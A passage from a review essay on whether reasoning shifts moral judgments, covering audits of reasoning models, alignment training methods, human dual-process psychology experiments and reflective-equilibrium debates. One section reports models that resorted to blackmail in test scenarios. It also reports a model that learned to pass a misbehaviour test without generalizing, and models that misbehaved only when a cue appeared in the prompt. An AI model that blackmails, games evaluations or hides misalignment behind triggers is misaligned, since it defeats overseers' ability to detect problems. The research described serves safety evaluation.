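| Reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 15.8% | 31.4% | 14.4% |
| Distillation | 52.5% | 32.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |

Accuracy on the ethics questions fell by more than half in the models trained by imitation, but these models also refused most of the questions, so the fall is poor evidence that their moral views changed. The figures of 25.7 percent correct and 82.7 percent refused also add up to more than 100 percent. Either the accuracy covers only the questions that the models answered, or some responses counted as both refusals and correct answers.

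Under the other two methods, accuracy fell by only 6 or 7 points, and refusals again rose by more than that. A model that refuses to say whether it is wrong to frighten a child has become less useful, but it hasn't adopted different moral values.

The changes in other areas were mixed. When the prompt included examples of how to protect personal information, distilled models leaked it in 5 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for ordinary models. Models trained by imitation leaked it in 83 percent. The paper's summary chart shows a decline in all six areas, but the training method behind the results varies by area, and the privacy result comes from models trained by imitation.

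Kini and colleagues suggest that the declines come from a broad change in how the models respond, which they measure with KL divergence. For a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*, the total divergence splits into two parts:

- how much the distribution of chains of thought *z* has changed
- how much the distribution of answers *y* has changed for a given *z*, averaged over the new model's chains of thought

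Chains of thought are long, so small differences at each token add up, and the first part can be large even if the final verdicts haven't changed. On the ethics prompts, the measure was highest for imitation, the worst case. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 410 for imitation, 27 for distillation and 19 for reinforcement learning. It was less informative on the toxicity prompts, where the values for distillation and reinforcement learning were similar (357 and 346), even though toxicity rose by less than 3 points on average in distilled models and by nearly 14 in the others.

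The audit compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one, so its results include the effects of everything the extra training changed. Kaplan's experiment held the weights fixed and changed only whether the model reasoned. Training a model to reason could weaken its safety training, while the act of reasoning still brings out what is left of it.

### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

If fine-tuning can change a model's values by accident, developers also need to know which kinds of deliberate training last. Kutasov and colleagues showed that examples of good conduct work better with ethical reasons attached. They also compared behaviour on their test of fictional temptations with behaviour in other situations.

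Training on about 85 million tokens of cases built to resemble the test cut misbehaviour on the test to about 1 percent, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on cases like the test. Training on these cases had mostly taught Sonnet 4.5 to pass the test, which also made the test less useful for detecting problems.

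Giving reasons doesn't seem to be enough. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each response under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, then rewrote it to match the relevant section more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The drafts presumably also contained reasons, so the quality of the reasons appears to matter a lot.

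Training on documents that describe a model's principles can influence what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they first train on documents about different principles. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

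OpenAI's results were less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made no substantial difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and tests, so it isn't clear why their results differ. OpenAI calls its results early.

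In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published the work by Kutasov and colleagues, a member of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this description, as do the models that misbehaved only when the prompt mentioned fishing.

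### Testing with reasoning on and off

Kaplan recommends testing every reasoning model with reasoning on and off and reporting the difference. Many operators shorten reasoning or turn it off to save time and money. A company that fine-tuned Kaplan's 75 percent model and tested it only with reasoning on would find nothing wrong, and its customers might then use the model with reasoning off. Test reports should also state how long the model could reason and what happened to replies it didn't finish.

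A widening gap between a model's answers with reasoning on and off may be a warning sign that outsiders can check without access to the model's internals. In the original Qwen model, aligned answers about self-interest were 13 percentage points more common with reasoning on than off. The gap was 38 points in the model fine-tuned on 75 percent harmful data, but still only about 13 in the one fine-tuned on 25 percent, so a moderate gap doesn't show that a model is unchanged. To detect a smaller drift, a tester has to compare the model's answers without reasoning to those of a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

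Madur found that unmodified models rarely changed their moral verdicts when switched between reasoning first and answering directly, but fine-tuning them on direct answers could make the verdicts in the two modes differ.

Small drifts also take many situations to detect. With 30 situations, the smallest change Kaplan's test could reliably detect in Qwen was about 3 points with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, where the answers vary more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many situations. Most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness, so a better classifier would hardly reduce it.

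Testing both modes can still miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on flawed code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code. Testers therefore also need prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, which are hard to write without knowing what that data was.

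Turning off the chain of thought may also become a less informative test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, turning off the chain of thought removes less of that reasoning, and the modes with and without it may become more alike. A small gap between them would then be weaker evidence that fine-tuning had not changed the model's values.

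## Human experiments on deliberation and moral judgment

Psychologists can't switch off a person's reasoning, so they try to change how much people think before judging a dilemma. They set a deadline or add a simultaneous second task to make people think less, and they impose a delay or ask for reasons to make people think more. These experiments began more than twenty years ago, so there are many more of them than studies of reasoning in models, but some of the best-known results have not held up.

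### Two theories of what reasoning does

Most of the experiments test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009), automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several, while controlled thinking drives characteristically utilitarian ones. In the footbridge case, the thought of pushing someone sets off a strong emotional reaction, which usually outweighs the number of lives saved. The switch case sets off a weaker reaction, so people usually decide by the number of lives. If the theory is right, people who deliberate more should give more utilitarian answers.

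In a 2001 paper, *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt argued that a moral judgment usually comes as a quick intuition, and that people reason afterwards to justify it to others. In a well-known example, people judge a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and keep it secret. Most call this wrong and mention the risk to a child. When an interviewer reminds them of the contraception, many keep their verdict even though they can't find a reason that fits the story. Haidt accepted that other people's arguments can change a judgment, but thought that private reflection rarely does.

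Deliberation should move verdicts in one direction if Greene's theory is right, but mostly leave them unchanged and supply better justifications if Haidt's is. Madur's results for language models look more like what Haidt's theory predicts, since thinking mode changed the models' stated ethical theory more often than their verdict.

### Brain scans and a second task

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, scanned nine people's brains in each of two experiments while they judged 60 dilemmas. In "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, the agent seriously injures a particular person and does more than redirect an existing threat. "Impersonal" dilemmas included the switch case and whether to keep the money from a lost wallet. The rest had no moral content, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop. Personal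 dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory.

A second result, that people took longer to approve of personal harm than to disapprove of it, was an artifact. It had seemed to show that people must overcome an emotional reaction before approving. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that several of the personal dilemmas described harm with no compelling benefit. Almost everyone rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In dilemmas with a real conflict, approving took no longer than disapproving, and Greene accepted the correction.

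Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. The scans may show that the footbridge is a more emotional story than the switch, but not that people who would push have reasoned more than people who wouldn't. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) came closer to showing this, finding that people used brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control when a utilitarian answer required them to accept a personal harm. But Quinlan and Cohen note that activity in an area associated with emotion also predicted utilitarian answers in that study.

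Some of the better evidence for the emotional half of the theory comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotional responses. Greene reports that in one study these patients gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people. But the damage reduced their emotion and didn't make them reason more, so the result doesn't show that deliberation makes people utilitarian.

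In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested whether utilitarian judgments depend on reasoning by giving 82 people a second task while they judged moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of townspeople unless a parent smothers a crying baby. In the load condition, digits scrolled across the screen and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. The load slowed utilitarian judgments but had no effect on the speed of non-utilitarian judgments.

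However, the load did not make utilitarian judgments less common. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* called this puzzling, because the theory predicts fewer utilitarian judgments when people can't think properly. The article also suggested that looking for digits may interfere specifically with counting lives, in which case a task with letters or faces would be a fairer test. The experiment is good evidence that load affects how long people take to reach a verdict, but it doesn't show that reasoning changes the verdict.

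### Deadlines, puzzles and arguments

Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that people who had to answer quickly gave fewer utilitarian answers to dilemmas with a strong conflict than people who had to wait. A much larger experiment, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016), found no such effect. The 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for the 559 who had to wait. This difference was small, non-significant and opposite to the direction the theory predicts. A memory task made no significant difference either.

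In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried instead to encourage reflection by having some participants solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer before judging the dilemmas. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian answers.

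The second experiment in that paper used Haidt's story about the brother and sister. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending what the siblings did. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had time to think before answering. So reflection helped people tell a good argument from a bad one, even on a case that Haidt had used to show that reasons don't matter much. But the experimenters supplied the argument, and Haidt's theory already allows other people's arguments to change minds. A model that writes its own chain of thought is closer to a person reflecting alone.

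A project by Cova and colleagues that repeated well-known studies in experimental philosophy did not replicate either effect. It tested the digit task with 85 people and the puzzles with 298.

### The combined evidence

In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled 68 experiments with 14,003 participants. The experiments manipulated deliberation in four ways: giving participants a second task, exhausting or stressing them beforehand, using instructions or puzzles to encourage one way of thinking, and limiting their time. On average, more deliberation raised utilitarian judgment by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If 50 of every 100 people would otherwise give the utilitarian answer, an effect of this size would raise that number to about 53.

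Even this average may be too high. Many of the early studies were small. Suter and Hertwig's deadline experiment had 67 participants, for example, and three comparisons by Paxton and colleagues had 92, 72 and 17. Hardly any of the small published studies found an effect opposite to the one the theory predicts, which suggests that such results went unpublished. One correction for this publication bias lowers the average to −0.02. Another lowers it to −0.11, which would mean that deliberation makes people less utilitarian, but this second method tends to overcorrect.

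Greene argues that only personal dilemmas with a strong conflict can test the theory properly. In studies that used only such dilemmas, the average effect was 0.05 and not significant. The effect was larger in studies that confirmed their method had worked (0.11), among students (0.15) and in European samples (0.15). Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts a difference between Europeans and North Americans, and with this many subgroups some will differ by chance.

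Most of the variation was between effects measured within the same study, so the overall average may hide real effects in different directions. Such effects can be hard to interpret. In an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon, a demanding memory task made people less willing to accept killing one person to save five, but made no difference when the killing would save 500. This could mean that a large enough benefit is obvious without reflection. Quinlan and Cohen cite a different interpretation of the same data, in which the difference between 5 and 500 lives mattered only to people doing the demanding task.

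### The first answer is often the final one

Many of these experiments compare people who had more time to think with people who had less. In the two-response design, described in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020), each person instead answers the same dilemma twice. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, under a strict deadline and while holding a complex visual pattern in memory. They can then think for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

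*The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) used this design in four studies to test whether people must correct a deontological first impression to reach a utilitarian answer. Quinlan and Cohen give approximate shares for three of the four possible patterns, leaving about 5 percent for the fourth.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
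| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 5% |

Almost nine in ten of the people whose final answer was utilitarian had given that answer at once, so their intuition was already to save the greater number. Bago and De Neys concluded that the standard view, in which reflection corrects an emotional first response, needs revision.

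The table is still consistent with some pull toward utilitarian answers. About half of the responses that began as deontological changed after reflection, compared with roughly one in sixteen of those that began as utilitarian. Twice as many responses changed toward the utilitarian answer as away from it, whereas random wavering would produce about equal numbers of each. Utilitarian answers rose only from about 79 to 85 percent, but with so many at the start, reflection couldn't add many more. People may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent, which would hide some of the effect.

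People can also feel a conflict that their final answer doesn't show. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) tested whether people who give deontological answers also notice the case for saving more lives without having to work it out. They found that these people were less sure of their answers when duty and consequences favored different choices. People seem to notice both considerations from the start and to differ in how much weight they give each.

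### People who reason more

Another approach is to test whether people who reason well or enjoy reasoning give more utilitarian answers. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, using eight studies with 4,204 people. The behavioural evidence from ordinary dilemmas was inconclusive.

The researchers suspected that ordinary dilemmas don't distinguish people who accept a harmful act because its benefits are large from people who accept it because causing harm doesn't bother them much. To separate the two, they used process dissociation, which pairs each ordinary dilemma with a version in which the harm isn't worthwhile. In one pair, participants judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals to find a life-saving drug, and whether it is acceptable for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. Concern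 for consequences and aversion to harm conflict in the drug case, but both count against sacrificing animals for the cosmetic.

The method assumes that concern for consequences decides the answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*.

- Share of worthwhile harms rejected = (1 − *U*)*D*
- Share of pointless harms rejected = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

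*U* is therefore the difference between the two shares, and *D* is the first share divided by (1 − *U*). In this constructed example, two people answer ordinary dilemmas very differently but have the same concern for consequences.

| | Rejects worthwhile harm | Rejects pointless harm | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Person B | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

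Person B accepts more harms than Person A, including many pointless ones, only because B is less troubled by harm. B would still score as more utilitarian on an ordinary test, because B accepts 70 percent of the worthwhile harms and A accepts only 40 percent.

With this method, Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned better or more willingly tended to have a higher *U*, while *D* was unrelated to reasoning. Their measures of reasoning included puzzles, questionnaires about whether people enjoy thinking, and games that reward planning ahead. Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the strongest support for Greene's theory, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

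Experiments that changed how much people deliberated had a weaker effect on *U*. Across the twelve that Rehren could analyze this way, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. People who like to reason may have already thought about such questions and settled on a view, so another minute of thought adds little. That would fit the two-response results, in which most utilitarian answers came immediately. Alternatively, education or some other trait could lead to both better reasoning and more utilitarian answers.

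### What the utilitarian label covers

Greene's theory connects deliberation with utilitarian content, but the philosopher Guy Kahane objects that the utilitarian answers in most experiments are also the less intuitive ones. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) describes an experiment that separated the two by adding dilemmas in which the deontological answer is the less intuitive one, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. Eighteen people gave their unreflective judgments, and an answer counted as intuitive if at least 13 of them chose it. Another group then judged the dilemmas in a brain scanner. Their brain activity and behaviour depended almost entirely on whether an answer was intuitive, and hardly at all on whether it was utilitarian.

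If Kahane is right, deliberation helps people reach unusual conclusions of any kind. This would count against the idea that reasoning pulls toward a majority default, at least in people, because a person who thinks hard would be more likely to abandon the common view than adopt it. It would also explain why studies disagree about the direction of the effect, since the unusual answer differs from one dilemma to another.

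Being willing to push someone off a bridge is also only a small part of utilitarianism. *Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning* compares Greene's theory with a two-dimensional model. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone for the greater good, and impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, without favoring oneself or one's family. Trolley problems measure only instrumental harm. Several studies have linked high scores on it to callousness and psychopathic traits, although Patil and colleagues note that these traits go with less aversion to harm (a lower *D*), not more concern for consequences (a higher *U*). A reasoning model that pushes the stranger more often could likewise have a lower *D* or a higher *U*. Pfeffer's and Himmelreich's trolley tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't include cases of pointless harm.

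Quinlan and Cohen report a study in which five professional philosophers reviewed a standard set of dilemmas and found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in fewer than half. Quinlan and Cohen also object that labelling people's answers as utilitarian or deontological assumes that people never choose at random, make mistakes or follow some third principle. A group that answered by tossing coins would look half utilitarian and half deontological. GPT-4o-mini posed a similar problem when it answered yes to the switch case whichever act "yes" referred to.

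People may also act differently in a real dilemma than they say they would. In another experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button that sent it to a single mouse. In the hypothetical version, 34 percent of participants left the five to be shocked, compared with 16 percent when participants sat in front of what they believed was a working shock machine.

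### Care, fairness and the values of groups

Sacrificial dilemmas provide little evidence about whether reflection makes people's values more WEIRD. Haidt's moral foundations are more useful. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. WEIRD populations, and liberals within them, tend to give the last three less weight. If deliberation makes people give more weight to care and fairness relative to the other three, it moves them toward a WEIRD position.

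In 2017, Yilmaz and Saribay reported that participants prompted to think analytically gave more importance to care and fairness. But a 2011 study by Wright and Baril points the other way. When they gave American conservatives a distracting task or tired them out, the conservatives put less weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and so looked more like liberals. This suggests that these group values take effort to maintain, so more thinking should strengthen them.

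Neither result is secure. *Are we at all liberal at heart?* (Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol, 2021) tested Wright and Baril's idea in large preregistered experiments and found that intuitive thinking had no effect on any of the moral foundations. Yilmaz also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the null result is harder to attribute to scepticism from rival researchers. However, the 2021 paper tests whether less reflection changes values, and doesn't repeat the 2017 experiment.

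Other research suggests that the style of thinking matters more than the amount. Cultural psychologists ask people which two of three things belong together, such as a panda, a monkey and a banana. Analytic thinkers pair the panda with the monkey because both are animals, while holistic thinkers pair the monkey with the banana because monkeys eat bananas. Westerners choose the analytic pairing more often than East Asians do. In *Liberals Think More Analytically (More "WEIRD") Than Conservatives* (2015), Talhelm, Haidt and colleagues found that American liberals also chose it more often than conservatives did. They also reported that brief training in analytic pairing moved people's opinions on social issues in a liberal direction.

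A chain of thought usually divides a problem into parts and applies general rules, so it resembles the analytic style. This resemblance could lead models to a WEIRD default even when they reason in Korean. But it is only an analogy, and brief training effects of this kind have held up poorly in psychology. When Zhang and colleagues had models reason step by step, their survey answers didn't shift toward Western values overall.

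### Reasons that are easy to state

Asking people to explain themselves is probably the closest human equivalent of a chain-of-thought prompt. In 1991, Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from very good to very poor. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had. A second study found a similar pattern when students chose which courses to take.

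Wilson and Schooler think this happens because much of what makes a jam good is hard to put into words. People who have to give reasons pick features that are easy to name and sound plausible, such as chunkiness, and then adjust their opinion to match what they wrote. This resembles the idea that a model's reasoning favours common arguments, and it explains why a model might choose a textbook answer, since textbooks are full of well-phrased reasons. But experts' ratings provide a standard for jam, and most moral questions have no comparable standard. The experiment also shows only that people moved away from the experts, not that they converged on the same opinion.

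More effort can also lower accuracy on questions that have a definite right answer. De Neys describes an experiment with questions such as whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. One shortcut is to notice that all the numbers are even and answer no. On problems where the shortcut worked, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better than people with higher scores, who tended to work through the steps and sometimes made mistakes.

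Thinking about the reasons for a choice seems to make people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Nyx Ng and colleagues found this in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, using dilemmas that vary the consequences and the relevant norm separately, so that a preference for doing nothing isn't mistaken for respect for a norm. Each participant in the three experiments judged 48 dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. In the self-driving dilemmas, reasoning first also moved models' stated reasons toward duties and rights, but their choices moved toward saving more lives, a shift toward consequences that Ng's participants did not show.

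Reflection may also fail to remove plain inconsistencies. People who judge the footbridge case before the switch case tend to judge the switch case more harshly than people who see them in the other order, although the order is morally irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that professional philosophers were as susceptible to such effects as other people. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

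*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether reflection makes people's judgments depend less on the order in which they see cases. Some participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider each case carefully. The order still affected their judgments, and the effect was about as large for philosophers who said they were experts on the subject or already had a stable opinion. If deliberation led people to a settled principle, the order should have mattered less to those who had deliberated most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts are similarly sensitive to the layout of a prompt, and we can't assume that a longer chain of thought would fix this.

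### People and models compared

Patil and colleagues compared different people and found that better reasoners were more concerned with consequences. Himmelreich similarly compared different models and found that the reasoning models were more willing to push the stranger. The effect is much smaller when studies hold the person or model fixed, or randomly assign people to think more or less. Rehren's average effect is close to zero, and Madur found no common direction of change when the same model answered with thinking on and off. For both people and models, whatever makes them good reasoners may matter more than the reasoning done on a particular question.

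In two-response experiments, people changed their answer about 16 percent of the time after reflection, while the models in Madur's study changed 1 to 9 percent of their verdicts. The comparison is rough, partly because people gave their first answers under a deadline and while doing a memory task, which probably added errors for reflection to correct. Reasoning has shifted some models' answers much more, as in the self-driving dilemmas and GPT-4o's public goods game.

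People's doubts and response times show conflict between intuition and reflection. Greene reports that in the 2008 load experiment, when participants had no second task, those who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while the others were faster with deontological answers. A model's response time reveals little about such conflict because it depends mostly on how much text the model writes. Repeated sampling or the probability of each option is a better measure, and by that measure some models show almost no conflict, such as GPT-4o on the footbridge case. Models can also decline to answer, as o3-mini often did, whereas experimenters usually make people choose.

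How reflection affects a person's moral judgment depends on their first answer. In Bago and De Neys's studies, most people kept their first answer, but among those who started with a deontological one, some kept it and others switched. Averaging over people hides these differences, just as averaging over models hides differences between developers. A hundred samples from one model differ only by chance, whereas a hundred people differ in upbringing, religion and temperament. The five models in Madur's study are more like five participants, though they learned from much of the same text.

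The human evidence is also geographically narrow. Of the 89 effects in Rehren's analysis with a known location, 76 came from North America or Europe. Experiments on WEIRD participants can't show whether deliberation would bring people elsewhere closer to WEIRD values, which would be the human parallel to the cultural version of the claim about models.

The comparison between people and models is weakest for answers given without reasoning. Experimenters use a deadline or a second task to try to see what a person thinks before deliberation corrects it. A model's direct answer already reflects human deliberation, because the model learned it from text in which people had argued at length about trolley problems, and from later training on which responses people prefer. People learn their intuitions too, but few learn them mainly from written argument, and none have them adjusted afterwards through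 ratings of thousands of their replies.

Depending on its training, a model can therefore give its more considered answer either directly or after explicit reasoning. Harmful fine-tuning mostly damaged the direct answers of Kaplan's Qwen model, while Anthropic's training on ethical advice put considered reasons into Claude's direct answers. When the two answers differ, a developer has to check how the model was trained to produce each before treating one as intuition and the other as reflection.

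## Arguments over whether the pull is a correction or a loss

A developer who knows how training shaped a model's direct and reasoned answers still has to decide which answer is better. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near his ageing parents, and the model recommends the job only after reasoning. The reasoning may have corrected a careless direct answer, or replaced one reasonable view with another that is easier to defend in writing. The same doubt applies to a default from training that appears with or without reasoning.

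### Considered judgments and first reactions

The case for correction draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that some moral judgments are better evidence than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls counted a judgment as "considered" only if the person had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. This excludes judgments made when people are frightened, badly informed or likely to gain from the verdict.

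Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their considered judgments and general principles until the two agree. Any belief can change in the process. Someone who finds that a principle has an unacceptable implication, for example, must give up either the principle or their objection to the implication. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology.

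Explicit reasoning can expose arbitrary differences between verdicts. For example, a person who excuses a friend's theft but condemns the same theft by a stranger will struggle to state a principle that fits both verdicts. In Madur's study, thinking mode similarly made some models' verdicts depend less on a person's background.

But a chain of thought is only a small part of the process Rawls described. It usually applies principles the model already has to a single case, and the next conversation starts with the same principles. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) instead locates that process in the work of developers, who revise principles, training data and reward models as they see how a model behaves. On that account, the developer's policy for the model, rather than an individual answer, can reach equilibrium.

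Critics also object that a coherent set of beliefs can still be wrong. Someone who is certain that morality requires random killing could find principles consistent with that belief. Defenders reply that a view is at least more credible if it has held up in comparison with rival views.

Reflection can also leave biases in place, as when the order of the cases swayed professional philosophers. Defenders answer that wide reflection includes the research on such biases, so a person who knows about them can compensate, for instance by judging the cases in both orders. That is a reason to trust well-informed reflection, but not to trust an answer just because more reasoning came before it.

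### Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene gives a more specific reason to trust deliberation. He argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about unfamiliar moral problems, meaning those for which evolution, culture and personal experience haven't prepared them. He concludes that people should rely more on conscious reasoning for such problems.

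Greene (2017) explained the idea in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* with an experiment on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. After researchers feed it until it is full, under some conditions it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, because training has attached a value directly to pressing the lever. A rat that understood the lever as a way to get food would stop.

Greene thinks people's reluctance to push the stranger off the footbridge works in much the same way. They have learned that violence nearly always has bad results, and the feeling persists in an invented case where violence has the best result.

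In Greene's account, a good intuition requires representative examples and feedback that matches the learner's values. The footbridge case is unlike the examples people learned from. In moral disputes between groups, the feedback is a problem because each group tends to reward its members for sharing its views. When two groups' intuitions contradict each other, at least one group must be wrong, so agreement with local opinion can't be the test of a good answer.

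Language models may have both problems, since their examples come from written text and much of their feedback comes from a limited set of raters. But the cases unfamiliar to a model differ from those unfamiliar to people. The footbridge dilemma is common in training data, though it is remote from most people's lives. Disputes over grazing rights may be rare in text even if they are routine in a herding village. Under Greene's rule, the model should rely on reasoning for the grazing dispute, but that is also where it has the least relevant knowledge to reason from.

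Philosophers have also challenged the argument as it applies to people. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, re-examine that part of the argument and Greene's claim that deontological judgments respond to a morally irrelevant factor, namely whether the agent uses direct physical force.

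Greene also concedes that longer deliberation may not remove bad intuitions. Strong ones can dominate the final judgment, or the result may be a compromise between good and bad intuitions. Greene's remedy is "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, which also considers scientific findings about how our intuitions arise and when they fail. A model would need similar information about its own training, which it can't get just by thinking longer about the user's question.

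### Whose reasons count as good

The argument that the pull is a loss starts from the standards that reasoning applies. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes research in which Native American (Menominee) children often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat. European-American children tended to group them by biological category, though neither way is a mistake.

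Sourati and colleagues worry that people will come to see the explicit, linear steps of a chain of thought as the correct way to reason, and that more intuitive or associative styles will lose out. This is a concern about the future rather than a finding, but something similar could happen in moral reasoning. In the case of the job abroad, the parents' past sacrifices for their son may matter a great deal to the family, yet look weak beside a general principle about personal autonomy.

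Those who see the pull as a correction can reply that an argument's origin doesn't determine whether it is sound. Greene points out that the founding utilitarians opposed slavery and defended women's rights against some of the most firmly held beliefs of their time. A model that only reproduced the opinions of that time would have been less useful to either cause.

That reply works only if the reasons have some support beyond being familiar. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a similar requirement for reflective equilibrium, called the independence constraint. A background theory supports a principle only if it rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle. If a model learned a principle and the standard examples of it from the same textbooks, the fit between them adds little support.

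Agreement between models raises the same problem. Suppose five judges each get a yes-or-no question right 70 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If the judges are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five are repeating the same source, the odds are only 7 to 3. Models trained on much of the same text fall between these two cases. Even if reasoning makes them agree more, as Madur's disputed cases tentatively suggest, they may not be more accurate. Althoubi found that reasoning also made wrong answers more likely to coincide.

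### One answer for millions of users

Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI's models have a utilitarian default rather than having taken a utilitarian turn, and thinks the default may be more worrying. Unlike genuine reasoning, a default gives the same answer whatever the details of a case, and it gives that answer to a very large number of users who may be inclined to defer to it.

Several experiments in the review by Sourati and colleagues suggest that such influence is possible. In one, people wrote with a model built to favour one point of view, and their own survey answers then shifted towards that view. In another, Indian participants who used a model to write about subjects such as food wrote more like Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

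The review also cites work showing that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge a lack of long-term studies of how models affect people's thinking. The experiments concern language models in general, so they don't show that reasoning adds to the effect.

The other side can answer that variety isn't always worth keeping. If a model persuades many people to give up a cruel or false belief, it does some good even though it reduces the diversity of opinion.

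### Cultural variety and human rights

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether less Western models give more answers that conflict with human rights. They asked five models, all now old, questions from the World Values Survey. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer breached any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of regional charters for Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

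The second column below shows how strongly a model's answers favoured Western countries, where 0 means no preference. The other columns give the percentage of answers that breached each document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Asia | Arab world | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
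| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

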